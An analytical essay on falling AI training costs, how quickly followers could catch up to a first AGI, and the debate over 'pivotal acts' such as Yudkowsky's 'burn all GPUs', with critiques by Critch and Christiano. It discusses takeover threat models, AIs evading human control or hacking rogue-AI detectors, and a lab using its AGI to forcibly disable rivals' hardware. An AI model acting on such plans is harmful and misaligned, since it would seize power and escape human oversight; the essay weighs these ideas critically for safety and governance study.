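*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or grew about 1.4-fold a year (h ≈ 1.4). If the first AGI costs $1 billion to train, cheaper hardware alone would cut the cost to $1 million in about 20 years. If algorithmic efficiency also triples each year, the cost falls 4.2-fold a year and reaches $1 million in 4.8 years. The fall takes 3.2 years if efficiency grows sixfold a year, and 1.6 years if it grows 60-fold.

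Two examples from Pilz and colleagues are close to the slowest of these three rates. In 2017, it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify photographs in ImageNet, a standard test, with 93% accuracy. In 2021 it cost $5, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall of about 3.2-fold a year.

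The formula also gives how long a smaller budget alone would keep a project behind the leader. A project with a tenth of the leader's budget has to wait for the cost to fall tenfold, which takes 1.6 years if the cost falls 4.2-fold a year and about six months at the fastest of the three rates. Yudkowsky's figure of five other actors within two years is cautious by comparison. At 4.2-fold a year, a $1 billion system costs $57 million after two years, and thousands of companies could pay that. He presumably expected something besides money, such as skill or secrecy, to hold most of them back.

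The cost could fall more slowly than the formula predicts. Chip rental prices rose in early 2026, and if hardware stopped getting cheaper, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would take 6.3 years to bring the cost down to $1 million. The formula also leaves out the cost of staff and experiments, and the starting price is unknown. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like AGI needs very little compute, the first one may cost only about $1 million.

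### Why the estimates of efficiency differ

Published estimates of how fast the compute needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance falls range from about threefold to about 60-fold a year. Ho and colleagues (2024) found a fall of about threefold a year for language models from 2012 to 2023, considering only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), another paper by Ho and colleagues, gave a main estimate of sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Aaron Scher, appeared the same month and put the rate at 16-fold to 60-fold for models released between 2023 and 2025.

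Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares these and other estimates. Its author, who worked on some of them, guesses that software improves about tenfold a year, counting all stages of training. The table uses four estimates to calculate how long the cost of a capability would take to fall from $1 billion to $1 million, with h = 1.4. Ranges are 95% intervals in the first two rows and 80% intervals in the others.

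| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Years from $1 billion to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× (1.5× to 64×) | 4.8 (1.5 to 9.3) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× (2× to 50×) | 3.2 (1.6 to 6.7) |
| Epoch AI, author's guess | 10× (2× to 50×) | 2.6 (1.6 to 6.7) |
| MIRI, overall expectation | 20× (2× to 200×) | 2.1 (1.2 to 6.7) |

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher distinguishes frontier progress from catch-up. Frontier progress is how much the best systems improve through better methods, for a given amount of compute. Catch-up is how quickly the compute needed for an existing capability falls after somebody first reaches it. Step 5 is about catch-up, which proof of success and distillation can speed up.

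To measure catch-up, Scher chose a score on an index of ten benchmarks, listed the models that had reached it with less training compute than any model before them, and fitted a line through their compute over time. He repeated this for a series of scores. The estimated fall in compute ranged from about twofold a year to about 30,000-fold. The median was 16-fold, and an average that gave more weight to the scores with better data was close to 60-fold.

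The 30,000-fold slope is for a score that Grok 3 was the first to reach. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute, according to estimates. Algorithms had not improved that much in a week, so xAI had probably used more compute than the result required. A commenter on the post objected that catching up with a wasteful model is different from catching up with the best models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1, which the commenter also considered wasteful. The weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold.

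The commenter still thought the method exaggerated progress. But Scher predicted that the compute needed for one particular score would fall about 20-fold over the next year, and the commenter predicted about 13-fold. Both forecasts are well above the threefold figure from the older history.

The later paper by Ho and colleagues uses a formula in which a model's capability equals k times the logarithm of its training compute, plus a number for the quality of its software. They estimate k from families of models trained in similar ways, then use it to calculate the software quality of every other model. Any error in k therefore affects all those calculations, and Scher points out that k comes from only 12 models, all versions of Meta's Llama. When Ho and colleagues checked their result with a method like Scher's, they got about tenfold a year, with individual results from twofold to 400-fold.

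The 2024 estimate assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time, a weakness its co-author acknowledges in the Epoch AI post. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower, which would turn threefold a year into about 1.1-fold. In that case the fall from $1 billion to $1 million would take about 15 years.

Distillation may account for much of the faster catch-up. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, a model called DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model BERT while using 3% of its training compute. The 3% does not include the compute used to train BERT. Followers without access to the first AGI could not distill it, so one of the lower estimates would probably be a better guide for them.

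Higher running costs also offset some of the saving in training. Scher compares two models from Alibaba's Qwen family released 7.5 months apart. The newer one did better on tests with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a reduction of about 40-fold a year. But it reasons at length before answering, so it costs more to run than the older, larger model. He thinks this matters little for catastrophic risk, because running a model for a single harmful task is usually inexpensive. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns more generally against combining such figures. It argues that three estimates with halving times of six to eight months agree only by coincidence, since two are about training and the third is about running models.

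Newer models are also more likely to have been trained to do well on the benchmarks, which inflates every estimate of progress based on test scores. The Epoch AI post calls the evidence shoddy but still argues that the compute requirement falls several-fold a year, because different approaches all find rapid progress. That seems right for capabilities that developers have already demonstrated publicly.

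### Gains that appear only at large scale

If a better algorithm saved the same proportion of compute in every training run, small and large projects would benefit equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained small language models, removed modern improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute the models needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements had each saved less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an older design, whereas multiplying the separate savings would give 21.7, so multiplying published improvements will overstate progress.

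Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the known algorithmic improvements together reduce the compute needed for small training runs by less than 100-fold. The 2024 history by Ho and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold reduction between 2012 and 2023. To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with older LSTMs at several sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They estimate that it needed about 77 times as much at 2017 compute budgets.

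A new design saves a larger factor of compute at larger scales if its error falls more steeply than the old design's as compute grows. Suppose the old design's error is proportional to C^(−p) and the new one's to C^(−q), where C is training compute and q is larger than p. The factor saved in matching the old design's error is then proportional to C^(1 − p/q), where C is the old design's compute. If p is 70% of q, this factor doubles each time the old design's training compute grows tenfold.

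The other large gain came from correcting how developers divide compute between making a model bigger and training it on more text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended putting most of any extra compute into size, but in 2022 DeepMind researchers found that size and text should grow equally. The mistake reduced efficiency only slightly in small training runs but more in large ones. Extrapolating to the budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues can account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. The transformer and the better division of compute together contribute about 1,300-fold, and all the other improvements they include multiply that by only about 2.6.

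They conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than it has helped small ones. Their work also weakens the case for projecting the historical rate into the future. If researchers invented the transformer and never improved it, but developers used it in larger training runs every year, its advantage over an LSTM would grow with each run. An analyst who compared the newest models with LSTMs would find that efficiency grew every year. But a follower trying to rebuild a transformer would save nothing by waiting, so a would be 1 in the cost formula.

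Scher's estimates do not have this problem, because he tracked the compute needed to reach fixed scores over a period when nearly all the models were already transformers, and it still fell quickly. The Epoch AI post suggests that better training data probably accounts for most of the fall. GPT-2 and DeepSeek's V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold progress a year would make V3 about a million times as efficient, and their designs are too similar to explain that. The post also casts doubt on the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, who extrapolate their results across about five orders of magnitude of compute and did not test improvements in data or post-training.

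A new scale-dependent method could still let many followers start at once. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the example of a method that cuts the computation needed by a factor of 2 at 10^15 operations and 1,000 at 10^25. A capability that had needed 10^25 operations would need 10^22, so a project with a thousandth of the original budget could reach it. The projects with the largest budgets would gain even more. The requirement would fall in occasional large steps, so the formula's steady yearly rate would poorly predict when the next group of followers could start.

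### Frontier models on a gaming card

Epoch AI finds that a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming card that costs under $2,500, can run models that match the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be somewhat longer because of tuning for benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* describes such models as accessible to billions of people.

The owners of these cards did not train the models. Even one H100 would need about 40,000 years to repeat Grok 4's training and about 460 years to repeat the much smaller final training run of Kimi K2.5. People with gaming cards gain a capability only after a well-funded developer has trained a model that has it and published the weights. Several developers now do this within months of the leaders.

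So the finding supports step 5 only for followers who copy a finished AGI. Until people at home can afford to train a dangerous system, how soon they get one may depend more on whether a few developers publish or protect their weights than on how fast algorithms improve.

### The leaders improve too

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that more actors can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that an actor with a given budget can train a better system.

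Suppose the leader spends $1 billion on a training run, a newcomer can spend $1 million, and the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor of 4.2 each year. After 4.8 years, the newcomer can match the leader's first system. But if the leader is still spending $1 billion, its latest system would have cost $1 trillion at the old prices and with the old methods, so it remains ahead by the same factor of 1,000 in compute. If it has instead doubled its spending every year, it is ahead by a factor of about 28,000.

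Pilz and colleagues expect the largest investors to be the first to encounter dangerous capabilities, such as designing biological weapons or evading human control. Others acquire the same capabilities later, as costs fall, or immediately if a leading developer publishes its model's weights, which nobody can reverse.

The leaders' advantage also depends on the task. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a developer with a thousand times the budget can barely do better than anyone else. But in a contest such as financial trading, a slightly better system can take most of the profit.

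A world-destroying AGI might resemble either case. If some fixed level of ability is enough to kill everyone, a newcomer that reaches it is dangerous however far ahead the leaders are. If the newcomer's AGI would first have to defeat the leaders' AGI, the performance effect protects everyone else, and a cheaply built AGI may be much less dangerous in ten years than it would be today.

### Can defences keep up?

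The second possibility is the basis of an important objection to step 5. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large developers could use their most advanced models to build defences before weaker models become a threat. For example, they could find flaws in widely used software and have them repaired. Anyone who later trained an equally capable model could no longer exploit those flaws and would need a better model to do the same damage.

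The formula can include defence by assuming that, with algorithms held constant, defences multiply the compute needed to do a given amount of harm by g each year. The cost of a dangerous system then falls by a factor of h × a / g each year. If h × a is 4.2 and g is 2, the cost falls 2.1-fold a year and takes 9.3 years to go from $1 billion to $1 million, almost twice as long as without defence. If g is more than 4.2, the cost rises every year.

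Nobody has a good estimate of g, and it surely varies between kinds of attack. It could be high for attacks on software, because one repair can protect millions of computers, although hospitals and small firms may take months to install it. Pilz and colleagues suggest that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker. One person might need to make only one dangerous pathogen, while defenders would have to detect it, develop a vaccine and get it to billions of people. An AI might design the vaccine in a day, but factories and clinics would still need time to make and deliver it. If g is close to 1 for such attacks, the resources they require fall at nearly the full rate.

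An attacker can choose the method, so good defences against most attacks may not help much. If g is 10 for computer attacks and 1 for pathogens, a malicious person will turn to pathogens. An AGI with the wrong goals could make the same choice, and might also find a method nobody had thought to defend against.

Yudkowsky would reply that defenders may not survive their first mistake. His *Time* article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* argues that people who get superhuman intelligence wrong on the first try cannot learn from it, because they are dead. He was writing about building such a system, but defenders have a similar problem. Software companies and health authorities have learned much of what they know from attacks and outbreaks that got through. Defenders cannot learn this way if the first AGI to get through kills everyone.

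Falling costs also raise the number of attempts. To keep the total risk at 10%, defenders facing ten independent careless projects would have to limit each project's chance of getting past them to about 1%. With a hundred projects, the limit would be about 0.1%. Learning from failed attempts might make this easier, since a fix that stops one project might stop many others like it. But one unnoticed weakness could let the first competent attacker through.

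The defence argument is strongest when the leaders can trust their AI systems. They can then apply a thousandfold advantage in compute to security, medicine and the search for rogue AIs, and a latecomer would struggle to do lasting harm. Yudkowsky expects the leaders to still be struggling to make their own systems safe when the followers arrive. A developer that doesn't trust its strongest AI can't safely put it in charge of the world's computers or laboratories, and later in *AGI Ruin* Yudkowsky denies that a weaker, safer one would be enough. So defence would work better against criminals using older models than against a second AGI built before anyone has learned to control the first.

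The leaders would also need time. A project with a tenth of their budget could follow in 0.5 to 1.6 years at the rates used above, and a published model could arrive sooner. Developers can repair much software in that time, but building vaccine factories or replacing the old computers in a power grid takes years. Governments would have to start on these slower defences before the first project had built the system that made them necessary.

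## How the argument made a pivotal act seem urgent

A project that expected a careless rival to catch up within months could not count on slow defences, such as vaccine factories, being ready in time. Yudkowsky concludes that the project would have to use its AGI to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. He calls an action large enough to do this a pivotal act.

### What makes an act pivotal

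Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), has the fullest definition of a pivotal act. *Pivotal act* reserves the term for actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later" and warns against using it more broadly. Curing cancer would not qualify, because the danger from AI would be the same afterwards. Nor would a paper on truck drivers who lose their jobs to robots, even if one could argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth harms relations between countries, and that bad relations make an AI arms race more likely.

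Arbital compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences. Red aces are good and black aces are disastrous. Dealing continues until an ace appears or some other card stops the game, no matter how many harmless cards come first. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, while one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but not pivotal.

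Stopping rivals is only one way to meet this definition. In another of Arbital's examples, an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. Each researcher would then have 27 years to work on alignment for every day that passed, or 5,000 years over a six-month lead.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky uses "pivotal act" more narrowly, to mean an act that prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world. Most later arguments are about this narrower sense. According to the forum post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, the term caught on when MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021, and most people picked it up from context without reading Arbital's definition.

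### From close followers to a drastic act

Yudkowsky makes most of the case in the fifth, sixth and seventh points of *AGI Ruin*. According to the old argument, at least one careless project will follow the first within months or a few years. The combined argument is roughly that the first project can't stop that follower with a system weak enough to be safe, and nobody else will stop it either. The first project therefore has to use its AGI to stop all the others before the first careless one is ready.

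Yudkowsky makes this argument most explicitly when he discusses weak systems. A sponge is perfectly safe, he writes, but building one does not prevent Facebook AI Research, his example of a careless rival, from destroying the world six months later. Elsewhere in the essay, the rival arrives after one, two or three years. He doesn't calculate these figures, which only illustrate a short lead.

He also denies that there are any "pivotal weak acts", meaning acts that a harmless AI could carry out, that would stop every other AGI project, and that people can't do today without AI. People have looked for such an act and not found one, and he sees no reason why one should exist.

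A failed search is some evidence, but it isn't conclusive. Some tasks are beyond people only because they need too much labour. Engineers know how to look for flaws in software, but there are far too few of them to check all the software in use. With a large hardware surplus, a project could run a million copies of an AI with an ordinary engineer's skill to check it. This would make the world harder to attack, but it would not stop a careless project from training an AGI, so Yudkowsky could fairly say that it isn't pivotal. His claim is much more plausible for acts that stop rivals than for acts that limit the damage rivals can do.

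If the act needs a powerful AI, the project also can't rehearse it. Developers train today's systems on huge numbers of attempts, most of which fail harmlessly. Yudkowsky points out that a project couldn't try and fail a thousand times to destroy the world's graphics chips, if only because other people would notice. The AI would have to succeed the first time, using skills and goals it had learned in safer settings.

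### Why the example is about hardware

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", the graphics chips developers use to train AI. The *Pivotal act* entry on a personal wiki traces a version of this example to a dialogue between Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky, in which self-replicating nanosystems melt the chips.

Yudkowsky says he does not advocate this. He offers it as "a mild overestimate" of the power an AI would need to stop others from destroying the world. Nanomachines that hunted down every GPU would have to work in a very complicated environment, which would make them needlessly hard to align, so a sensible project would choose something easier. He doesn't name the easier act, because he thinks every known pivotal act is too far outside what people find acceptable to discuss. He was probably right about the reaction. When a blogger posted *Summary of "AGI Ruin"*,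 a commenter urged him to cut the section on pivotal acts before policymakers or military leaders saw it. The blogger kept the section but removed the mention of GPUs.

The example concerns hardware because widely owned hardware makes followers possible. Chips are physical objects that somebody can find and destroy, unlike an idea that thousands of researchers have already read about.

The compute requirement therefore determines how drastic the act has to be. If training an AGI took 150,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, as a repeat of Grok 4's training would, disabling the data centres of ten to twenty actors would stop every follower for a while. If Byrnes is right that one gaming card is enough, the act would have to reach every gaming computer in the world. Burning all GPUs would go slightly further than necessary if Byrnes is right, and much further if AGI needs huge clusters.

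The difference would shrink with time. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, the number of chips needed would fall from 150,000 to about 600 after five years and to three after ten. An act aimed only at large data centres would have to cover smaller and smaller ones. Burning every chip would not solve the problem permanently either, because factories could make more. A lasting act would also have to control chip production, or leave something in place to keep watching for new projects.

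### How much time the first project has

Suppose there are three worlds, and in each one a project has just built the first AGI and can control it well enough to give it instructions.

The first project has a careless follower six months behind it. In that time, the first project must choose a pivotal act, make sure its AI can carry it out safely, and complete it. No legislature or international body is likely to stop the follower within those six months.

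The second project has a five-year lead. It could spend four years on safety research and still act in the fifth, or it could show governments what its system can do and help them prepare. But the compute requirement keeps falling. If efficiency triples every year, the requirement would be 243 times lower after five years, and many more actors could then follow. A long lead therefore gives the project time to find something better than a pivotal act, but it doesn't remove the danger.

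The third project has followers two weeks behind, and all of them are careful. It does not need a pivotal act, however short its lead, because a follower that builds a safe AGI does not destroy the world.

What sets the deadline, then, is the lead over the first *careless* project, which may be much longer than the lead over the next one. Suppose a new follower finishes every m months, and each has an independent chance c of being careless enough to cause a catastrophe. The expected time until the first careless one is

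m/c.

If a rival project finishes every two months and half of them are careless, the first project has an average of four months before a careless one finishes. If only one in twenty is careless, the average is 40 months, although the next rival is still two months away. The first project can't rely on having all 40 months, because there is about a one-in-four chance that at least one of the six rivals that finish in the first year will be careless.

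The chance that a project is careless is also unlikely to stay the same. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams take more risks when their rivals are close. Later followers may also have less money and skill. If followers arrive more and more often, even a small share of careless ones will soon cause a disaster.

A short lead makes a pivotal act more urgent but also more dangerous. Suppose an act attempted immediately has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, because nobody has had time to make the AI safe, and each year of safety work halves that chance. It falls to 57% after six months, 20% after two years, and 2.5% after five years. If the project expects ten followers, each with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe if it does nothing is about 40%. A project with a six-month lead would then do better not to act, while one with a five-year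 lead could greatly reduce the danger by acting.

Yudkowsky would disagree with the 40%. He writes that he would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. That is sensible only if the alternative is much worse, and he thinks the alternative is almost certain death for everyone. If doing nothing has a 99% chance of ending in catastrophe, acting after six months is better even with a 57% chance of catastrophe. His conclusion therefore depends on near-certainty that the followers would cause a catastrophe, as well as on a short lead.

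A pivotal act also depends on a large capability lead. At today's pace of AI progress, a project six months ahead might have strong reason to attempt one but be unable to carry it out.

### Does planning the act make things worse?

Evidence that AGI will need enormous clusters, or that rivals will be slow to find the missing idea, weakens the claim that the first project would have only a short lead. The best-known criticisms of pivotal acts are compatible with that claim and would matter even if rivals were only six months behind.

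Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, wrote *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) after hearing dozens of people argue that the first AGI project should forcibly shut down the rest. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction. He also agrees that if a first, safe project lets others continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI eventually, though he would rather say that the *world*, not the project, lets them continue. But he denies that the first project should therefore build weapons against its competitors' hardware.

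Critch thinks a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it reaches AGI. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had doubted that such things were possible or worrying. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology, so the company would not have to do everything alone at the last minute.

He also expects the plan to do harm long before anyone carries it out. A laboratory that intends to sabotage its competitors has to hire people who are willing to do so, or at least tolerate it. Such people will find it hard to cooperate with other institutions and may come to suspect each other. When some of them leave, competitors will hear of the plan, fear for their property and safety, and race harder. If the laboratory does get a powerful AI, its staff will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them.

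A small game shows how this might start a race. *Claim: Credible plans for a "pivotal act" may drive AI race dynamics* considers two equally able developers, each deciding whether to pursue AI aggressively, in a world where the first friendly AI gives its owner immediate control of all other AI development. Suppose each developer values a catastrophe at −1, the status quo at 0, winning at 1, and a rival's victory at 0. Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe is 40% if either or both race, and that if both race, each is equally likely to come first. The table gives the expected payoffs.

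| | B races | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A races** | A −0.1, B −0.1 | A 0.2, B −0.4 |
| **A holds back** | A −0.4, B 0.2 | A 0, B 0 |

A and B each do better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. If winning were worth only 0.5 because the winner did not get to control everyone else, a developer who raced alone would expect a payoff of −0.1. Neither would then have a reason to race if it trusted the other not to.

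Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable hardware quickly in an emergency, such as devices that produce an electromagnetic pulse without a nuclear explosion. But he objects to AGI developers being the ones who plan to build and use them.

One commenter on his post replied that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." The commenter wrote that people who talk about pivotal acts imagine a world in which most organisations don't care about the danger, and that telling them this is a job for the United Nations doesn't help if they can't persuade the United Nations to do it. The commenter considered this pessimism about institutions rather than a fallacy. Another commenter thought most supporters of a pivotal act would admit it is unlikely to work, but believe regulation is even less likely to.

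These replies weaken Critch's alternative more than his warning. A plan to attack competitors could frighten them into racing even if regulation is hopeless. His alternative also needs time, but mostly before the first AGI, so a lead of a few weeks would be enough if governments were already prepared. It would fail if AGI arrived the way Byrnes expects, from a system that does nothing impressive until it is almost finished, because there would be no alarming capabilities to show anybody in advance.

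### Many smaller reductions in risk

Two months after Critch's post, Christiano answered Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided, because the risk can fall a great deal without any single act being pivotal. Aligned AI systems could speed up alignment research and demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous. They could also use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively. By "free energy" he presumably means easy opportunities, such as badly defended computers and profitable inventions that nobody has made yet.

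Small reductions can add up. If followers pose a 50% risk and ten separate measures each remove a fifth of the remaining risk, the risk falls to about 5%. The first measure cuts it only to 40%, and no single measure decides the outcome. Arbital's deck of cards makes this easy to miss because it compares single cards, not combinations.

The measures add up only if they cover each other's gaps. Yudkowsky's example of a useless measure is using GPT-4 on Twitter to improve public debate, which he thinks would do nothing to stop a careless laboratory six months later. Ten such measures would constrain the laboratory no more than one. Christiano's three measures are better, particularly the last, because a follower's AGI would be less dangerous if other AIs had already fixed the insecure computers and taken the easy profits.

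Christiano can accept that rivals will be close behind. His main objection is to the idea of a sudden jump from harmless AI to AI that can destroy the world. He expects AI to get better at research gradually, and thinks that systems able to double the pace of AI research could also greatly speed up alignment work. In his view, by the time an AI could overpower humanity with nanotechnology, earlier systems would either have killed people in more ordinary ways or have transformed human research. If he is right, a project six months behind would have a great deal of help available, most of which would not exist yet if the jump were sudden.

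He also objects to how much power a pivotal act would require. A laboratory strong enough to forcibly restrict everyone's computers could impose almost anything else on the world, and governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how hard it would be to take over the world covertly and how strongly governments would respond. A project might therefore provoke an attack by trying to prevent a disaster, and it could lose its lead if others discovered its plans early.

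Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that keeping everybody from building powerful AI would take a kind of international coordination that has often failed, and that the world might respond unproductively even if it agreed about the danger. But he thinks that such coordination, though it would be unusual, is still much more likely to succeed than Yudkowsky thinks humanity is to survive. Preferring force would require extreme confidence that policy will fail, and he doubts that Yudkowsky knows enough about government to be that confident. This is a strong objection, since a pivotal act also needs several unlikely things to go right, including aligning a very powerful AI on the first attempt.

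### Acting together

In a second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch suggests that many institutions could bring about a change as large as a pivotal act. He imagines an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of electromagnetic-pulse devices shuts down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. One company might design the devices, and various states might install them in their territory. Critch doesn't claim that this system would be enough, or that humanity will coordinate. He thinks this approach would be safer than a single laboratory's plan because it could happen in stages and would alarm fewer people.

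Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He suspected the honest answer involved a global dictatorship, and said he had chosen to talk about burning GPUs "to be frank about these things being scary". Other commenters worried about false alarms, since setting off such a device in China or Russia might look like a missile attack. One argued that a system complicated enough to recognise rogue AI would also be complicated enough for the AI to hack.

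Sharing out the work doesn't make the result gentle, but it does change who has to trust whom. A government can inspect a data centre on its own territory under its own laws, while a private company would have to break in. Inspectors also don't need nanotechnology, so an act that requires a dangerously powerful AI when one company does it alone might need a much weaker one, or none, when governments do it together. Yudkowsky says there are no pivotal weak acts because other actors of about the same strength would resist. The more those actors agree to the act, the less that reason applies. Arbital lists a united world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as a borderline case of a pivotal event.

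Several careful projects could also gain time by combining. Suppose three of them reach AGI within two months of each other, and the first careless project is nine months behind the first of the three. The leader has only weeks if the three see each other as threats, but if they trust each other, they have nine months minus the time they need to agree, and they can pool their hardware. Pooling would have given OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic over a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

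Some evidence suggests that people inside these companies would welcome such an arrangement. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* includes *Pacing the frontier* in a list of recent reading. In that statement, more than 1,350 employees of leading AI developers call for an international effort to create the technical and political tools for managing the speed of AI development. Signing a statement is much easier than giving up a lead, so this is only weak evidence that the companies would cooperate under pressure.

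A coalition would be most useful if the short lead were mainly over other careful projects. It would help much less if AGI could be trained and run on a gaming card, because the first careless project might then be a small, unknown group. Even if AGI required a lot of compute, the members would have to keep large numbers of chips away from careless newcomers, or stay far enough ahead to defend against them, for as long as the requirement kept falling.

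## What restraint by the leading projects would change

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that if the leading projects decided not to build AGI yet, they would only postpone the deadline. Even if all the powerful actors held back together, weaker ones would keep gaining the ability to build AGI, unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide.

The effect of restraint by the leading projects therefore depends on what else stops. Suppose an AGI would cost $1 billion to train today and the leading projects refuse to build it. The table shows what the same AGI would cost later if, each year, a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation and algorithmic efficiency triples. The third row assumes, for illustration, that efficiency only doubles each year because of a shortage of chips for experiments.

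| What continues while the leaders hold back | Cost after 2 years | Cost after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware progress and research | $57 million | $0.8 million |
| Research only | $111 million | $4 million |
| Research only, at a slower pace | $250 million | $31 million |
| Neither | $1 billion | $1 billion |

If only the leading projects pause, their lead shrinks by a month for every month they wait, until a follower catches up. How long this takes depends on who else pauses. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate the timing in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI's Technical Governance Team. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China paused too, the next closest actor would probably need a couple of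 years. They add that nobody knows how far today's best systems are from superintelligence, so a follower that caught up might still have years of work ahead.

Followers might also slow down without anyone to copy. If half of a follower's pace came from reading the leaders' papers and training on their models' answers, a six-month gap would take a year to close. But the number of possible followers would keep growing. After five years the AGI in the first row would cost less than $1 million, so the leaders would face thousands of poorer rivals instead of a few rich ones. The delay could still be worth having if people used it to make AI safe or to build defences, though Yudkowsky's "only" would be fair if they didn't.

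Hardware could be limited in two ways. The first is to stop chips from getting cheaper, which Sandberg had in mind in 2010 when he suggested slowing Moore's law. Bostrom's book gives reasons to want this. According to *Superintelligence 27*, an entry in the book's online reading group, he thought that more hardware would let people build AI with less understanding, and would give a better chance to small projects, which are less likely to care about safety. But slowing chip progress would achieve little by itself, because research alone brings the cost down to $4 million in five years, as the second row of the table shows.

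Governments could instead limit how many chips anyone can gather in one place. This would lengthen the leaders' calendar lead at first, because followers could not start. If an AGI takes 150,000 chips today and efficiency triples every year, a follower limited to 1,000 chips could start in about four and a half years. Everyone else with 1,000 chips could start at about the same time, so the number of followers may jump after the limit has held it down for a while.

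If research stops as well, neither the compute requirement nor anybody's ability to meet it changes much. The number of possible followers stays about the same, and the leaders keep their advantage, although their skills and equipment slowly deteriorate. The main danger to their lead is cheating, since a project that works in secret for a year gains a year on everybody who obeys. So Yudkowsky's exception for a halt to both kinds of progress holds if the halt can be enforced.

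### The case for building sooner

Some people have drawn the opposite lesson from hardware overhang, that AI should come early. Sandberg considered this in *Why early singularities are softer*. He doubted that anybody would maintain protections against a late, sudden breakthrough, since by definition most people would not see it coming. One alternative was to remove the obstacles to AI software while hardware was still scarce, but he presumed that somebody would already have done so if it were easy. Another was to hurry brain emulation, the scanning of a human brain to run it as software. He thought emulation would arrive more gradually because it depended more on hardware, though missing knowledge could delay it too and leave an overhang.

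Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, brought the argument to a much larger audience in February 2023. Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* quotes him as writing that shorter timelines seem more likely to lead to a slower takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang". A slower takeoff would give people more time to adapt and to solve the safety problem by experiment.

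Suppose developers normally make their largest training runs five times bigger every year. If a two-year ban left chip production and budgets untouched, the first run after the ban could be 25 times as large as the last one before it. People would then face two years' worth of change within a few months. Without the ban, the same change would come in smaller steps, with some time to study each one.

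In the same essay, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman also wrote that the most advanced projects might at some point have to agree to limit how fast their training compute grows, and that slowing down at critical junctures would probably be important.

On the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* answers Altman's argument by pointing out that the hardware used to train a model becomes available as soon as training ends. It can then run large numbers of fast copies of that model, as Meta's Llama 3 cluster could have done.

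This is a good answer, because such a surplus appears whether AGI comes early or late. Hurrying shrinks only a surplus that builds up while software lags behind hardware. It might still help a little, since an early AGI would have fewer chips elsewhere in the world to spread to.

Yudkowsky and Soares add on their site that even an AI that used much of the world's computing power might be clever enough to find better algorithms and chip designs, and that a thousand smarter-than-human AIs could soon follow. A data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a person about as much as a large light bulb, so there is plenty of room for improvement. On a point that has little to do with hardware, they also argue that a steady supply of ever smarter AIs wouldn't teach people how to make one safe, because developers grow these systems by training and don't know how to make them care about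 anything in particular. Altman, by contrast, expected developers to learn most from working with capable models.

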